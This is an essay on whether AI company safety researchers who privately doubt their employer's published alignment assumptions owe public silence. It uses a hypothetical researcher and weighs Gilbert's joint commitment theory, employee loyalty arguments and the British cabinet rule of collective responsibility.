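# Do AI company staff who doubt official safety assumptions owe public silence?

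## What it means to disbelieve a company's stated safety assumptions

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents explaining how they expect to keep those systems safe. Their plans rest partly on claims that nobody can yet check about how soon much stronger systems will arrive, how hard alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend) will be, and similar matters. A stated assumption is a claim about AI safety that a company publishes as the basis of its plans. Some employees do not believe their employer's stated assumptions. Whether they may say so in public depends partly on what members of a group owe one another, and partly on loyalty, contracts and employment law.

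Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, works on an AI company's safety team. The company has announced that it can align models much stronger than today's by improving its current alignment methods step by step. Ruth helps build those methods and thinks the work is worth doing, but after seeing the internal results, she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the announcement is true. Nobody has lied to her or asked her to lie, and she knows of no crime. Next month she will speak on a public panel, where someone will probably ask her whether the methods will work.

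### What companies have published

Google DeepMind has set out its assumptions as a numbered list. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, name five "core assumptions" behind the company's plans for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (The level they have in mind is a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

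1. Developers will go on building frontier systems within the current paradigm, which combines growing computation and data with learning, search and better algorithms.
2. AI capabilities will not stop advancing once they reach the level of the most capable humans.
3. The date at which highly capable AI will arrive is uncertain.
4. AI that automates research could set off accelerating growth, because better AI would produce still better AI.
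5. Capabilities will not jump suddenly so long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The plan relies on each assumption. Because Shah and colleagues expect no sudden jump, for instance, they propose to test their approach on each generation of models rather than trying to make it hold for arbitrarily capable systems. They give evidence for the assumption about the current paradigm, but they also argue on practical grounds that nobody could plan at all without some basic model of how AI will develop. They then name two ways it could prove wrong. Progress might stall, which would make much of the research pointless but also reduce the danger, or a new paradigm might displace the current one, in which case many of the plans would "no longer be appropriate". The list is still in use. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, called the 2025 paper the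 best place to read their team's overarching vision and said that it had helped them organise their work internally.

The claim that Ruth doubts is not among the five. The closest claim comes earlier in the paper, where Shah and colleagues discuss which risks their approach covers. They suggest that overseers have enough advantages to supervise a system moderately stronger than themselves, though perhaps not a superintelligence. Shah and Farquhar add that progress on aligning current models has "a good chance" of carrying over to the models that will substantially speed up AI research. Someone who puts the chance of success with *much* stronger models at 20 percent could agree with both statements.

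*Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March 2023 and still had on its website in August 2026, is harder still to disagree with. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic declines to say which is true. It aims its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios because safety research is most likely to change the outcome there, which doesn't imply that those scenarios are the most probable. It also commits to acting as though a pessimistic scenario might be true until there is sufficient evidence against it. Since the document doesn't say how likely each scenario is, an employee with Ruth's 20 percent estimate would not contradict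 it.

Anthropic has since published firmer claims. In a passage of its Frontier Safety Roadmap dated 22 February 2026 (the goals were last revised on 19 October 2026), the company states that its current alignment assessments and monitoring are sufficient to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)". An employee could disbelieve that claim. But it covers only the models of that time, not much stronger ones, and readers can easily overlook such limits. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that certain paragraphs dealt only with failures similar to those it had identified in that model, not with all future alignment risks.

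Of the real documents, OpenAI's undated page *How we think about safety and alignment* is the closest to the announcement in Ruth's case. OpenAI believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but immediately adds that this is "not yet proven". It also asks for feedback from people who may disagree with its position, but doesn't say whether that includes its own staff.

Ruth's company states its assumptions more bluntly than any of these three, which keeps the case simple. Much apparent dissent from real documents may be compatible with what the company wrote.

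### Belief, acceptance and credence

Ruth's 20 percent is a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes a standard way to measure a credence, as the most the person would (or should) pay for a bet that returns one unit if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Ruth thinks the methods are four times as likely to fail as to work, so she would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if they work.

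No number on this scale clearly marks where a credence becomes a belief. In the encyclopedia's example, a lottery ticket holder may be 99.99 percent confident of losing and still regard the result as an open question, while plainly believing, with much less confidence, that their son is at school. Ruth, at 20 percent, clearly disbelieves the announcement. A colleague at 55 percent is harder to classify. She thinks the company is more likely right than wrong, but if she gave her number on the panel, many listeners would hear it as dissent.

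To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in work or planning, without necessarily believing it. Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, argues that people choose what they accept but not what they believe. He gives the example of a toll bridge whose future traffic nobody knows. The engineer accepts an unrealistically high figure so that the bridge will be strong enough, and the financial manager accepts an unrealistically low one so that the venture will not go bankrupt. Neither believes the figure they use. One person might even do both jobs and accept both figures without confusion. Similarly, cosmologists assume a perfectly uniform universe in some calculations, though they all know the assumption is false, because the equations are otherwise unmanageable.

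Acceptance therefore depends on context, a point central to Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992). Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, and Bratman holds that doing so is more than mere supposition or pretence. A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but won't take this for granted before checking, because so much depends on it.

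This is why Ruth can work from an assumption she doubts without being dishonest. She can open a research plan with the premise that the methods will scale, even though her whole team knows she doubts it. She may also have good reason to do so. Suppose a year of her work would cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points if the methods scale, and by nothing if they don't. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they scale, the expected reduction is one percentage point, which may be more than any other project open to her would achieve. Anthropic's choice to concentrate on intermediate scenarios follows the same logic.

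The defence has limits. The bridge engineer picks the figure that does least harm if it proves wrong. An optimistic assumption about alignment does little harm when it guides the choice of experiments, but when it guides the decision to release a powerful model, an error harms other people. Ruth can therefore reasonably accept the assumption for experiments and reject it for release decisions, and she has grounds to object if her managers use it for both without saying so. Motives also matter. Mosterín lists social advancement among the reasons people accept ideas. A researcher who accepts the company's premise to advance a career isn't lying, but outsiders will be misled if they take the researcher's presence on the team as a sign that the premise is sound.

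Mosterín also holds that someone who accepts a claim is disposed to affirm it when asked. This does no harm inside the project, where everyone understands "yes, the methods scale" as a statement of the working premise. But when the public audience at the panel asks Ruth whether the methods will work, they want to know what she thinks, and if she says yes, she misreports what she believes. Even if she owes public silence, that duty can hardly require her to affirm the claim.

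### Five things Ruth might do

Arguments about staff who "speak out" tend to run together several acts that have little in common apart from embarrassing the employer.

Ruth could say on the panel, without qualification, that present methods will not align much stronger models. She would then be contradicting her company's view without acknowledging it. Listeners who see the company's name on her badge may think she is stating its position, or suspect that its staff privately disagree with what it publishes.

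She could make the same forecast with a personal disclaimer, words such as "speaking personally" that mark a statement as her own view and not the group's. She might say that her company expects the methods to scale and that she herself would give it one chance in five. This makes clear that she isn't speaking for the company, but the company may still object, since the audience has learned that an informed insider rejects the official view. The form is familiar. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, for example, is a public essay that its author adapted from a document written for an internal Anthropic audience. The line between personal and company views can also blur, especially near the top of a company. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), moves within one sentence from what "OpenAI will continue" to do to what "I believe"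 is required beyond that. The wording distinguishes his view from the company's, but a chief scientist's "I" on the company's website carries some of the company's authority.

Revealing confidential facts is a separate act that requires no disagreement. Suppose Ruth's 20 percent rests on an unpublished test in which the methods failed. She can announce the number without describing the test. Anthropic gives all full-time employees an unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap but withholds parts from the public, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. An employee there could dispute the published sentence about sabotage without revealing anything redacted. But a forecast without evidence persuades few people, so an employee who gives an opinion may soon feel pressed to produce the evidence.

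Ruth could also resign and publish her reasons. People may take her more seriously because she gave up her job, but she would lose access to internal results and influence over the work. Resigning does not by itself free her to disclose anything, since agreements she signed may still bind her after she leaves.

Or she could say nothing in public, by declining the question or turning down the panel, and still argue fiercely with her managers every week. This silence is different from answering yes, but it is not always neutral. If her name is on a paper that argues from the assumption, some readers will assume she believes it.

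Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and it can overlap with these acts. It often involves confidential facts, and it may go to a regulator and never reach the public. Ruth's credence alone doesn't fit this definition well, because she has no wrongdoing to report and the danger she sees is a matter of judgement.

### Where a duty of silence could come from

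If Ruth owes silence, she owes it to someone and for a reason. The possible reasons differ in what they forbid her to say and in who can release her from the duty.

Ruth might owe public silence to her colleagues. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people can enter a joint commitment that none of them can cancel alone, and that a group can in this way believe something its members need not believe personally. If Ruth is bound by such a commitment, she owes the others some restraint whatever her contract says, and her manager has no authority as a manager to excuse her. She might instead owe loyalty to the company because it pays her and trusts her with its plans. The company can waive that duty, which might count against even a carefully disclaimed remark if the remark did enough damage.

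Contractual duties are narrower and more definite. A confidentiality agreement, which forbids revealing a company's non-public information, would cover the failed test but not Ruth's opinion. A non-disparagement agreement could cover her opinion too, because it forbids criticism of the company even where the criticism is true or already public. The law can impose duties on her that are not in any agreement she signed, but it can also protect some disclosures or make some promises unenforceable.

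Any of these can be present without the others. Ruth may owe her colleagues something even if she has signed nothing. If she has signed a sweeping agreement, she may or may not have owed anyone silence without it. Neither her signature nor a court ruling that set the agreement aside would settle whether she would wrong her colleagues by speaking.

There are four main positions on what Ruth should do with her 20 percent. On Gilbert's view, she owes it to her colleagues not to contradict the company's stated assumption unless she makes clear that she is speaking for herself. A second position is that she should argue her case to colleagues and managers but not to the public, even with a disclaimer. Defenders of a right to warn hold that she may tell the public about the risks she sees, and that her company must not forbid her to do so or punish her for it. The most demanding position is that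 she ought to speak publicly, because her silence would wrong the people who would be harmed if the methods failed.

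## Joint commitment theory and the duty not to contradict the group

Gilbert's view of what Ruth owes her colleagues follows from her account of group belief. She rejects the simplest account, that a team or a company believes a claim when most of its members do. She calls accounts of this kind "summative" because they add up individuals' beliefs. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, for example, held that to call the industrial working class determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. Gilbert argued against summative accounts in *Modelling Collective Belief* (1987) and proposed a "joint acceptance" model instead. She introduced the idea of joint commitment two years later in her book *On Social Facts*.

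Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* (2014), illustrate the objection with small talk. Joe, wanting to be pleasant, says "Lovely day!" to Karen, and Karen, wanting to be agreeable, says "Yes, indeed!" When Fred then grumbles to them about the weather, Karen tells him that "we" think it's a lovely day. Her remark seems correct whatever she and Joe privately think. Żełaniec (2015), in *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, reports a second example, from Gilbert's 2014 book *Joint Commitment*. The same people might make up both a court of law and a poetry reading group, and the two groups might take different views of a poem's merits, even though adding up the members' opinions would give the same total for both.

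If Gilbert is right, Ruth's company could believe that its methods will scale even if every employee puts the chance at 20 percent. It is a mistake to read the announcement as a survey of staff opinion, though many people probably do.

### How people become jointly committed

Gilbert starts with decisions that people make alone. In her 2015 paper *Joint Commitment*, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then reproaches herself. Even if she chose the cafe on a whim, she has made a mistake by her own standards because her decision still stood. But she could have changed her mind at any moment without owing anyone an explanation. Two or more people can also commit themselves together, as one, and the commitment then belongs to all of them.

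Suppose Ruth's safety team has eight members, who met before the announcement to settle what they would tell management. After two hours the team lead says, "So we think the current methods will scale." The other seven nod or say yes. Ruth nods because she is tired and wants to get back to work.

On Gilbert's account, each of them has now expressed readiness to be committed, with the others, to believing the claim as a body. A person can be ready for this without believing the claim. Gilbert and Pilchman mention people who go along to end the discussion, or to defer to someone powerful or curry favour with them. Gilbert adds in *Life in Groups* (2023) that a person can be ready even under strong external pressure, including a threat, so long as they would rather make the commitment than suffer the penalty. Ruth's nod would therefore count as an expression of readiness even if she had feared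 for her job.

The eight must also express their readiness in a way that makes it common knowledge, meaning roughly that it is entirely out in the open among them. If Ruth had sat still and later sent the lead a private message of assent, the others would not have known where she stood, and the eight would not yet have been jointly committed. But she nodded in front of everyone, and the team doesn't also need a vote, a promise or a signed document. Each member is ready without conditions. If each were instead saying, in effect, "I will if you will", everyone would be left waiting for someone else to go first. All of them understand, though, that the commitment begins only when everyone has shown the same readiness.

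The eight are now jointly committed to believe "as a body" that the methods will scale. Gilbert means that, in the right circumstances, they must all talk and act as though they represented a single person who believes this. She does not suppose that the group has a mind or consciousness of its own.

Gilbert calls this the basic case. In the other kind, people jointly commit themselves to let a person or body decide such things for them. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a group whose members are jointly committed to believe, as a body, whatever their leader expresses belief in on certain occasions. When the leader says that eating meat is wrong, the whole group is committed to believing it, including members who have not yet heard. A large company could hardly commit its staff in any other way, though it is a separate question whether ordinary employees have ever given their executives such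 authority. Ruth's nod in the meeting makes her a party to the joint commitment even if she has never given anyone that authority.

### What the parties owe one another

In a prize lecture, *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand that he keep going and to rebuke him for stopping. A bystander is not obviously in that position. Gilbert treats these descriptions of their relation as equivalent: José owes it to Marta to keep walking, he has an obligation to her to do so, she has a right against him that he do so, and she has the standing to demand it or to rebuke him if he doesn't.

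Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she suggests that someone with standing to demand an action demands it as, in a sense, their own. On her account, Marta has this standing because she helped make the joint commitment, and so helped determine how both of them ought to behave. Ruth's seven colleagues stand in the same relation to her. If Ruth flatly contradicts the team's view, any of them can say, "We settled this." A researcher at a rival company might think her remark foolish, or even lose money because of it, but could not make that complaint.

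Having the standing to rebuke Ruth does not make it right to do so. A colleague who knows why she spoke may have good reason to keep quiet, just as Marta may have standing to order José to keep going when it would be better to ask whether his leg hurts.

Gilbert denies that these obligations are moral, mainly because people can owe each other conduct that morality forbids. If thieves plan a robbery together, each can demand that the others turn up. A thief who stays at home lets the gang down, even though he ought to stay at home. The obligation comes from their commitment, whatever they committed to do, and it can arise even from a meeting in which some members intimidated the others. Gilbert therefore suggests that joint commitments create a third kind of right, alongside moral and legal rights.

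She also separates what people *ought* to do from what they *owe* someone. Sophia ought to turn round and walk to Cafe Rosso, all else being equal, but she owes this to nobody. The parties to a joint commitment ought to conform to it, all else being equal, and they also owe this to one another. A party's own contrary wishes don't count against this "ought" at all, so Ruth can't excuse herself by saying that she dislikes the claim or that contradicting it would make her look independent. Moral considerations can count, and Gilbert accepts that sufficiently dire consequences can morally require a party not to conform. It is harder to say how far a danger to the public would release Ruth, but Gilbert allows that Ruth might be right to speak even though her colleagues keep their standing to rebuke her for it.

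Unless the parties have some special understanding, none of them can end the commitment alone. If Ruth studies new results overnight and becomes even more doubtful, she is still a party to it. The team could release everyone by agreeing to drop the claim, or let it lapse as people stop repeating it and nobody minds. Everyone might also abandon it at once, which Gilbert compares to a crew jumping off a sinking ship. A group can make leaving easier from the start. In another of Gilbert's examples, mountaineers tell their least experienced companion that they will turn back whenever he or she wants. A safety team could similarly agree that any member may reopen the claim after a failed test.

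Someone with the authority to make a commitment on a group's behalf may or may not have the authority to cancel it. People can also leave the group. If they are bound as residents of a street, for example, someone who moves away is no longer a resident. Similarly, if Ruth is bound as a member of the safety team, it seems she would stop being a party to the commitment when she resigns, without needing her colleagues' permission. In this respect the obligation is weaker than a contract that binds her after she leaves.

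### What Ruth may and may not say

Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, summarises the rules that Gilbert set out in 1987. No party has to pretend to believe the group's claim personally, but each must state it when appropriate. None may directly disagree with it without a preamble, Gilbert's term for a personal disclaimer such as "I personally do not believe ...".

According to passages of the 2014 book that Żełaniec quotes, the parties should also state the claim, in appropriate contexts, "with an appropriate degree of confidence", and should not call the claim or its obvious corollaries into question. So even if Ruth never denied the team's view directly, she would contradict it by implication if she announced without a disclaimer that the company will need entirely new methods for much stronger models. Her colleague who puts the chance at 55 percent would also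 need a disclaimer before giving that number, because someone who believes that the methods will scale does not normally add that it's little better than a coin toss.

How much the commitment affects conduct other than speech depends on what the group believes. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that a group belief that smoking is bad constrains whether members smoke, whereas a group belief in the big bang hardly affects anyone's daily life. A group belief that alignment methods will scale falls somewhere between these. It gives Ruth reason to do her share of the experiments that assume it, which she is already willing to do.

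All these duties hold only in what Gilbert calls relevant circumstances. In an example from *Life in Groups*, Jack and Jill have jointly adopted the goal of painting a room. They must speak as representatives of someone with that goal when they talk to each other, or when one of them represents both to a third party. But when Jill's friend Babs asks her what she is doing at the weekend, Jill can speak for herself.

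A team meeting plainly counts as relevant, so Ruth breaks the commitment if she announces there that the methods won't work, as though the group had never taken a view. She is free to say, "Personally, I doubt this will work, and here are the results that worry me," and to try to change the group's mind. Townsend discusses an example of Gilbert's in which three allied states believe, as an alliance, that bombing a country will achieve their goal. One delegate asks whether it really will, another doubts it, the third agrees, and the alliance has a new belief. The delegate who asks doesn't break the rule against calling the group's view into question, because he speaks for his own country rather than the alliance, which works much like a personal disclaimer. If nobody could raise a doubt on their own account, a group could hardly ever revise its beliefs through discussion.

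The conference panel is less clear-cut. Ruth's badge carries her company's name, and if the company sent her or the chair introduced her as its representative, she is in the same position as Jill speaking for both painters. She would then wrong her colleagues by saying flatly that the methods will fail, but not by giving her own estimate with a personal disclaimer. Gilbert allows disclaimed remarks and makes no exception for those that cause embarrassment, so Ruth would have kept her side of the joint commitment even if her estimate became a headline and lost the company a customer.

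Suppose the chair instead asks Ruth what her company thinks. As its representative, she is obliged to give the company's answer, and she can do so honestly. "We think they will scale" is true if the group believes it, just as Karen's remark about the weather was true, though "I think they will scale" would be false. The audience may not notice the difference, so an honest speaker in Ruth's position has a reason to point it out even when the joint commitment doesn't require her to.

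The disclaimer only marks an opinion as Ruth's own. If she said, "Speaking personally, nobody on my team believes this," she would be disclosing her colleagues' opinions, and they might have a separate complaint about that.

A social media post is the hardest case because it has no definite audience. The 2014 book describes a human rights seminar whose members have jointly committed to the view that the notion of group rights is viable. They owe it to one another to express that view while the seminar is in session. If a friend raises doubts with one of them elsewhere, Gilbert thinks the member is presumably free to reply without any disclaimer. A post to a few friends about Ruth's doubts resembles that conversation. A post to thousands of strangers, under a profile that names her employer, is more like the panel. Her colleagues may also read it, and the presence of other parties matters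 in Gilbert's examples. If John and Doris are jointly committed to believing that Doris will recover from an illness, neither may baldly say in front of the other that she won't.

The seminar also differs from a company in a way that counts against Ruth. It forms its view for its own discussions, whereas a company publishes its assumption for outsiders to read. It would be odd if the parties to a published claim owed one another support for it only in private. Ruth would therefore be wise to put the disclaimer in the post itself, because a screenshot of the post will not include a general note on her profile that her opinions are her own. Gilbert expects the parties' behaviour in general, not just their words, to express the belief in the appropriate contexts, so a laughing emoji under the company's announcement could break the commitment just as a sentence could.

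### Why colleagues feel wronged, and how groups plan

Gilbert's best evidence is how people react when someone contradicts a view they had settled on together. In *Remarks on Collective Belief* (1994), she focuses on the offended rebukes that such remarks can provoke, and argues that these rebukes would be appropriate if speaker and hearers were jointly committed to the belief. A summative account gives no reason for the offence. If Ruth and her colleagues merely happened to hold the same opinion, and Ruth changed hers, they might be surprised or think her mistaken, but she would not have deprived them of anything they had a right to.

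Ruth's colleagues may be upset partly because she has damaged the company or made them look foolish, but such harm does not explain why people take offence when nothing is at stake. If Karen had agreed with Joe about the weather and then told Fred that it was a horrible day, Joe might well have said, "But you just agreed with me!" Harm also fails to explain why a disclaimer makes so much difference. Ruth's forecast may harm the company nearly as much with a disclaimer as without one, yet many colleagues would feel less betrayed if she included it. Gilbert's theory of joint commitment can explain this, because a disclaimer leaves the view in place as the group's.

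This argument still rests on how people talk and react in fairly simple examples. It shows that joint commitment fits those reactions well, but not that colleagues really have the rights they feel they have. Gilbert also argues from agreements, which nearly everyone accepts as a source of rights to demand and rebuke. If two people agree to dance, each can hold the other to it simply because they agreed. She thinks an agreement is a joint commitment, and that the same kind of commitment, with the same rights, exists wherever people do or believe something together.

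The theory's other attraction is that it explains how people who disagree can plan. The eight members of Ruth's team may have credences that range from 20 to 90 percent and change with every experiment, but they still have to decide which research to fund and what to tell the people who build the models. Private acceptance of a premise would give the others little security, since each member could drop it without telling anyone. A joint commitment stays in place until they release one another, and until then each can demand that the others comply. As Gilbert remarks, it is a better way to pin down oneself or somebody else than a personal decision. It also lets them cooperate without first persuading the doubters. José and Marta can be walking to the bank together even if each secretly hopes to turn back, and eight researchers can likewise pursue a programme together.

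Several philosophers have replied that the group merely accepts the claim and doesn't believe it, since the parties may commit themselves for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Gilbert and Pilchman answer with the case of six strangers in a train compartment, one of whom remarks that it's stuffy while the rest murmur agreement. They argue that a group can accept something only if the group itself has willed to accept it, and here no group existed before the murmuring to do the willing. They also suggest that concepts of belief and acceptance designed for individuals may not suit groups.

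The label matters little in Ruth's case, because both sides allow that the commitments exist, but the worry behind the dispute is more serious. Townsend imagines a tobacco company whose people jointly commit to believe, as a body, that smoking does not cause cancer, because the company would make more money if they did. Nobody has considered whether the claim is true. Townsend proposes that a group should count as believing a claim only if its members are jointly committed to it *as true*, which would make them answerable to questions about the evidence. Under that condition, if Ruth's team had settled on its line because investors would like it, the team would not believe it. If the team did believe it, Ruth would still owe her colleagues restraint, but they would owe her reasons when she challenged them. The condition seems an improvement for a safety claim, though Gilbert's own account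 doesn't include it.

### When the commitment suppresses doubt

Gilbert writes in *Life in Groups* that joint commitments do not necessarily promote the good, and she had earlier warned about their effect on science in her essay "Collective Belief and Scientific Change" (2000). Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, quotes the essay's central claim that a group belief can inhibit a scientist from "pursuing spontaneous doubt about the group view" and incline the scientist to ignore evidence against it. A scientist who contradicts the group risks rebuke, and perhaps ostracism. *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge* (2025) also cites the essay's point that the commitment may keep researchers from proposing new approaches. Outsiders are party to fewer of a field's commitments, which Gilbert thinks helps explain why they so often bring about scientific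 change.

A joint commitment may also affect what members privately believe. Ruth is allowed to doubt the claim, and to voice her doubt with a disclaimer. But someone who speaks and acts like a believer every working day may stop following up the occasional result that doesn't fit. Gilbert and Pilchman think it plausible that a person with no prior opinion will tend to adopt the group's. A new member of Ruth's team might come to believe that the methods will scale mainly because everybody at work talks as if they will.

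Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, apply this to physicists working on string theory, an attempt at a fundamental theory of physics. The physicist Lee Smolin criticised their community in his 2006 book *The Trouble with Physics*. Some young string theorists tell Smolin that they feel constrained to work on the theory whether or not they believe in it, in a passage quoted in First Things' *String Orthodoxy*. Weatherall and Gilbert argue that joint commitment explains the features of the community that Smolin describes. If string theorists are jointly committed to a set of beliefs, their obligations to one another can obstruct new ideas, the fair evaluation of those ideas, and changes in what the community believes. Weatherall and Gilbert suggest that the same obligations may help explain what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal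 science, in which researchers work within a framework rather than questioning it.

This evidence depends heavily on one critic's description. Smolin's colleague Joseph Polchinski thought that Smolin had exaggerated the sociological influences. Smolin writes in *Lee Smolin's Response* that he explained in the book why he did not think "groupthink" applied completely to string theorists, but that some of their reactions to the book made him revise his view. Young physicists might also feel constrained simply because most of the jobs are in string theory.

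Andersen's more general objection is that differences in training could explain the success of outsiders without appeal to joint commitment. Scientists learn to see problems in certain ways, and people trained elsewhere may find it easier to see them differently. Andersen also doubts that whole scientific communities often form joint commitments, since their members seldom have occasion to declare what "we as a scientific community" believe. The best candidates are consensus conferences, such as the 1994 meeting of the US National Institutes of Health on ulcers, where a panel of 14 heard 22 researchers and issued a statement on behalf of the field. Wray (2024) argues that the weight of the evidence, not joint commitment, is the main constraint on how scientific groups revise their beliefs.

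These objections are weaker for a safety team at an AI company than for a whole branch of physics. Ruth's team is small, its members meet every week, and the company regularly publishes what "we" believe. Andersen accepts that groups of this size form joint commitments, so if Gilbert's warning applies anywhere, it should apply to such a team. But Andersen also notes that these commitments can dissolve fairly easily when circumstances change, so the team's commitment may be easier to undo.

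Andersen also points out that scientists are likely to have other joint commitments, including one to share contrary evidence with colleagues. A researcher who finds such evidence must then break either the commitment to the theory or the commitment to share, and nothing in Gilbert's account makes the commitment to the theory more binding. Ruth's failed test puts her in this position inside the company, and she has good reason to show her team the result whatever it has agreed to believe. The wording of the group's view can ease the conflict. The ulcer panel described its statement as a "snapshot in time", and Andersen thinks this made the statement less likely to lead anyone to ignore later evidence. If Ruth's team had agreed only that the methods looked likely to scale *on the results so far*, a member could have brought a new result to the next meeting without contradicting anyone.

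## The case for staff keeping disagreement inside the company

On Gilbert's account, Ruth may state her 20 percent figure on the panel if she makes clear that it is her own. Defenders of internal dissent want her to keep her doubts from the public even with that disclaimer, though she may press them on colleagues and managers as hard as she likes. Their case does not depend on joint commitment, so it would apply equally to a researcher who had never nodded in agreement at a meeting.

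### Four arguments for keeping it inside

The simplest argument is that Ruth accepted a duty of loyalty with the job. The company pays her and shows her results that few other people can see. People are interested in her forecast mainly because she has that access. Even if she says she is speaking only for herself, listeners will give her opinion extra weight because of where she works. She would be using access the company entrusted to her in a way that harms it. A business ethics textbook's *Chapter 7 Summary* lists loyalty to the brand among employees' duties, along with protecting trade secrets, and a safety researcher who publicly doubts her company's main safety claim harms that brand.

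Another argument is that plans fail if people keep reopening decisions in public. Suppose Ruth's company can either improve its current alignment methods or develop a different kind, and each programme would take eighteen months. Managers hear both sides and choose the current methods. If the losers take their case to journalists and investors, the company may have to defend or remake the choice every few months, and might finish neither programme. A rule against such appeals also benefits Ruth when her side wins. But the argument works better against a campaign than against a forecast. Ruth plans to keep running the experiments, and one answer on a panel would do little to reopen the decision.

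Outsiders also have trouble telling an informed objection from a grievance. If a company has 1,000 researchers and 2 percent of them think its safety plan is hopeless, a journalist can find 20 people to say so. Almost any plan, good or bad, would have that many critics. Some of the 20 may object because they saw tests fail, and others because they missed a promotion, but the public can't check because the tests are confidential. Ruth's colleagues, however, can look at her evidence and rerun the test.

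But the public can't check the company's announcement either, and the company has a commercial reason to be optimistic. If the doubters all keep quiet, the public hears only from the company. A company worried about unrepresentative critics could anonymously survey its researchers on how likely they think its safety assumptions are to be true, and publish the spread of answers. That would be more informative than either the announcement or Ruth's answer.

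The fourth argument is that public disagreement makes people less candid inside the company. Managers who expect to read about their meetings in the news will write less down and invite fewer people, and then somebody like Ruth might never learn of the failed test. This would be a serious loss, because a company can correct only the mistakes that its people are willing to discuss. It is hard to establish how often managers react this way. British ministers and officials gave similar warnings about the country's freedom of information law, which lets the public request government documents. The House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the law in 2012 and could not conclude with any certainty that it had made officials less frank. That is weak reassurance, since nobody can find a memo that was never written. Still, the worry mainly supports a strict rule against repeating what *other people*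 said in meetings, and Ruth's number reveals only her own doubt.

### Whether a company can be an object of loyalty

Ronald Duska, a philosopher of business, denied that employees owe their companies any loyalty. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, identifies two premises in Duska's argument, that people should be loyal only where a relationship calls for "self-sacrifice without expectation of reward" and that working for a company doesn't call for it. Duska regarded a company as an instrument for making profit, and people don't owe loyalty to instruments. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, he concluded that whistleblowing involves no real conflict with loyalty, so employees who know that their company is harming society need only weigh what they owe society against what they owe themselves, given the likely reprisals. If Duska is right, Ruth may owe her company whatever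 she promised in her contract, but she doesn't owe it loyalty.

Corvino replies that the argument fails on either reading of the phrase about self-sacrifice. On a narrow reading the first premise is false, because friends usually expect something from each other and loyalty between them is still appropriate. On a broad reading the second premise is false, because many jobs sometimes ask people to give more than they get back. Hajdin (2005), in *Employee Loyalty*, examines four reconstructions of Duska's argument, including Corvino's, and rejects them all. The other three rest on employers' failure to return loyalty and on the commercial and instrumental character of employment. But Hajdin adds that refuting Duska does not show that employee loyalty is justified, since its defenders have the burden of proof.

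The best positive reply explains what a sensible employee could be loyal to. Ewin (1993), in *Corporate Loyalty*, describes a Procter & Gamble executive who, red in the face, told a Stanford class that his company made the best toilet paper on the market. He was loyal to the company with those standards, and would have withdrawn his loyalty if it had turned to fifth-rate products for a quick profit. It would be strange if someone could be loyal in this way to a toilet paper maker but not to a company whose declared purpose is to prevent catastrophe. Duska's description of companies also fits some AI developers badly. Anthropic, for example, describes itself as a public benefit corporation dedicated to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks.

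This reply defends loyalty to a company, but it doesn't establish the duty of silence Ruth's managers want. Ewin thinks an employee who is loyal to a company because of its standards won't cover up its mistakes and will want them "revealed and corrected". An employee who is loyal because the company confers prestige cares more about its reputation, and may hide faults or issue misleading press releases. A manager who asks for silence for the company's sake could easily encourage this loyalty to prestige. The philosopher Robert Larmer goes further, holding that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. Even Corvino, who defends loyalty in business, agrees with Duska that it doesn't conflict with the duty to blow the whistle.

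Ewin also suggests that disloyal acts are always wrong in some other way. Leaving for a better offer is not normally disloyal, but an employee of twenty years who takes the firm's secrets to a rival is both disloyal and dishonest. If Ruth reveals nothing confidential and says only what she believes, it is hard to say what other wrong she has done. Loyalty gives her good reason to take her doubts to her managers first, and to avoid embarrassing the company for the pleasure of it. Any duty to stay silent after they have heard her has to rest on the practical arguments about planning, outsiders and candour.

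An organisation may also forfeit loyalty through serious failure, and greater claims may override it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* entry. Managers who refused to look at Ruth's failed test would have a much weaker claim on her silence than managers who studied it and disagreed.

### The cabinet rule

Britain's cabinet has strict rules for keeping disagreement internal. Under the convention of collective responsibility, set out in the Ministerial Code, ministers may "argue freely in private" but must maintain "a united front" once they have reached a decision. They must also keep their discussions private. A minister who cannot defend the decision in public should resign.

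Robin Cook resigned from the British cabinet on 17 March 2003 because he opposed the invasion of Iraq, and he explained why to the House of Commons that evening. His colleague Clare Short had called the prime minister's policy "reckless" on the radio eight days earlier, yet she stayed in the cabinet until May. The convention that ministers publicly support government policy or resign depends on the prime minister to enforce it, and Tony Blair evidently preferred to keep her.

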